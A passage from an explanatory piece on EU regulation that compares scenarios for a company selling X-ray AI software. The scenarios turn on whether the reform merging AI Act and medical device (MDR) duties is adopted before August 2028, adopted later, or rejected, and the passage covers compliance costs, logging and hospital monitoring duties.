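| Move rejected | – | From 2 August 2028 | – |

**If the reform is adopted before August 2028**, the company launches with an MDR certificate alone. By March 2028 it has already written its chapters on training data and logs, so it saves less than a competitor that starts later. Those records may still help it convince hospitals and meet any requirements the Commission adds. Hospitals that buy the software have no duty under the AI Act to monitor it. If the Commission never uses its new powers, this will not change.

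**If the reform is adopted later**, the company faces the most awkward outcome. It pays the full initial cost of complying, which the Commission estimates at up to €319,000, for duties that apply for seven months. A rival that sold its first copy in March 2028 and did not change the design never has to comply. On 1 March 2029 the company could legally switch off its logs, and hospitals could stop the monitoring they had just organised. Neither would be sensible if the Commission was about to require the same things again. Legislators could avoid most of this by keeping the AI Act's duties in force until their replacements apply.

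If legislators reject the part of the reform that would end the double regime, the X-ray company will have to meet both laws from its first sale, through one assessment by one notified body. Any relief would have to come from the delegated acts and guidelines that the Commission must issue by 2 August 2027. Legislators could still pass the rest of the reform. The company might then get a lower class, a plan for retraining under the MDR and fewer audits. Some simpler software might also leave the high-risk category through Rule 11.
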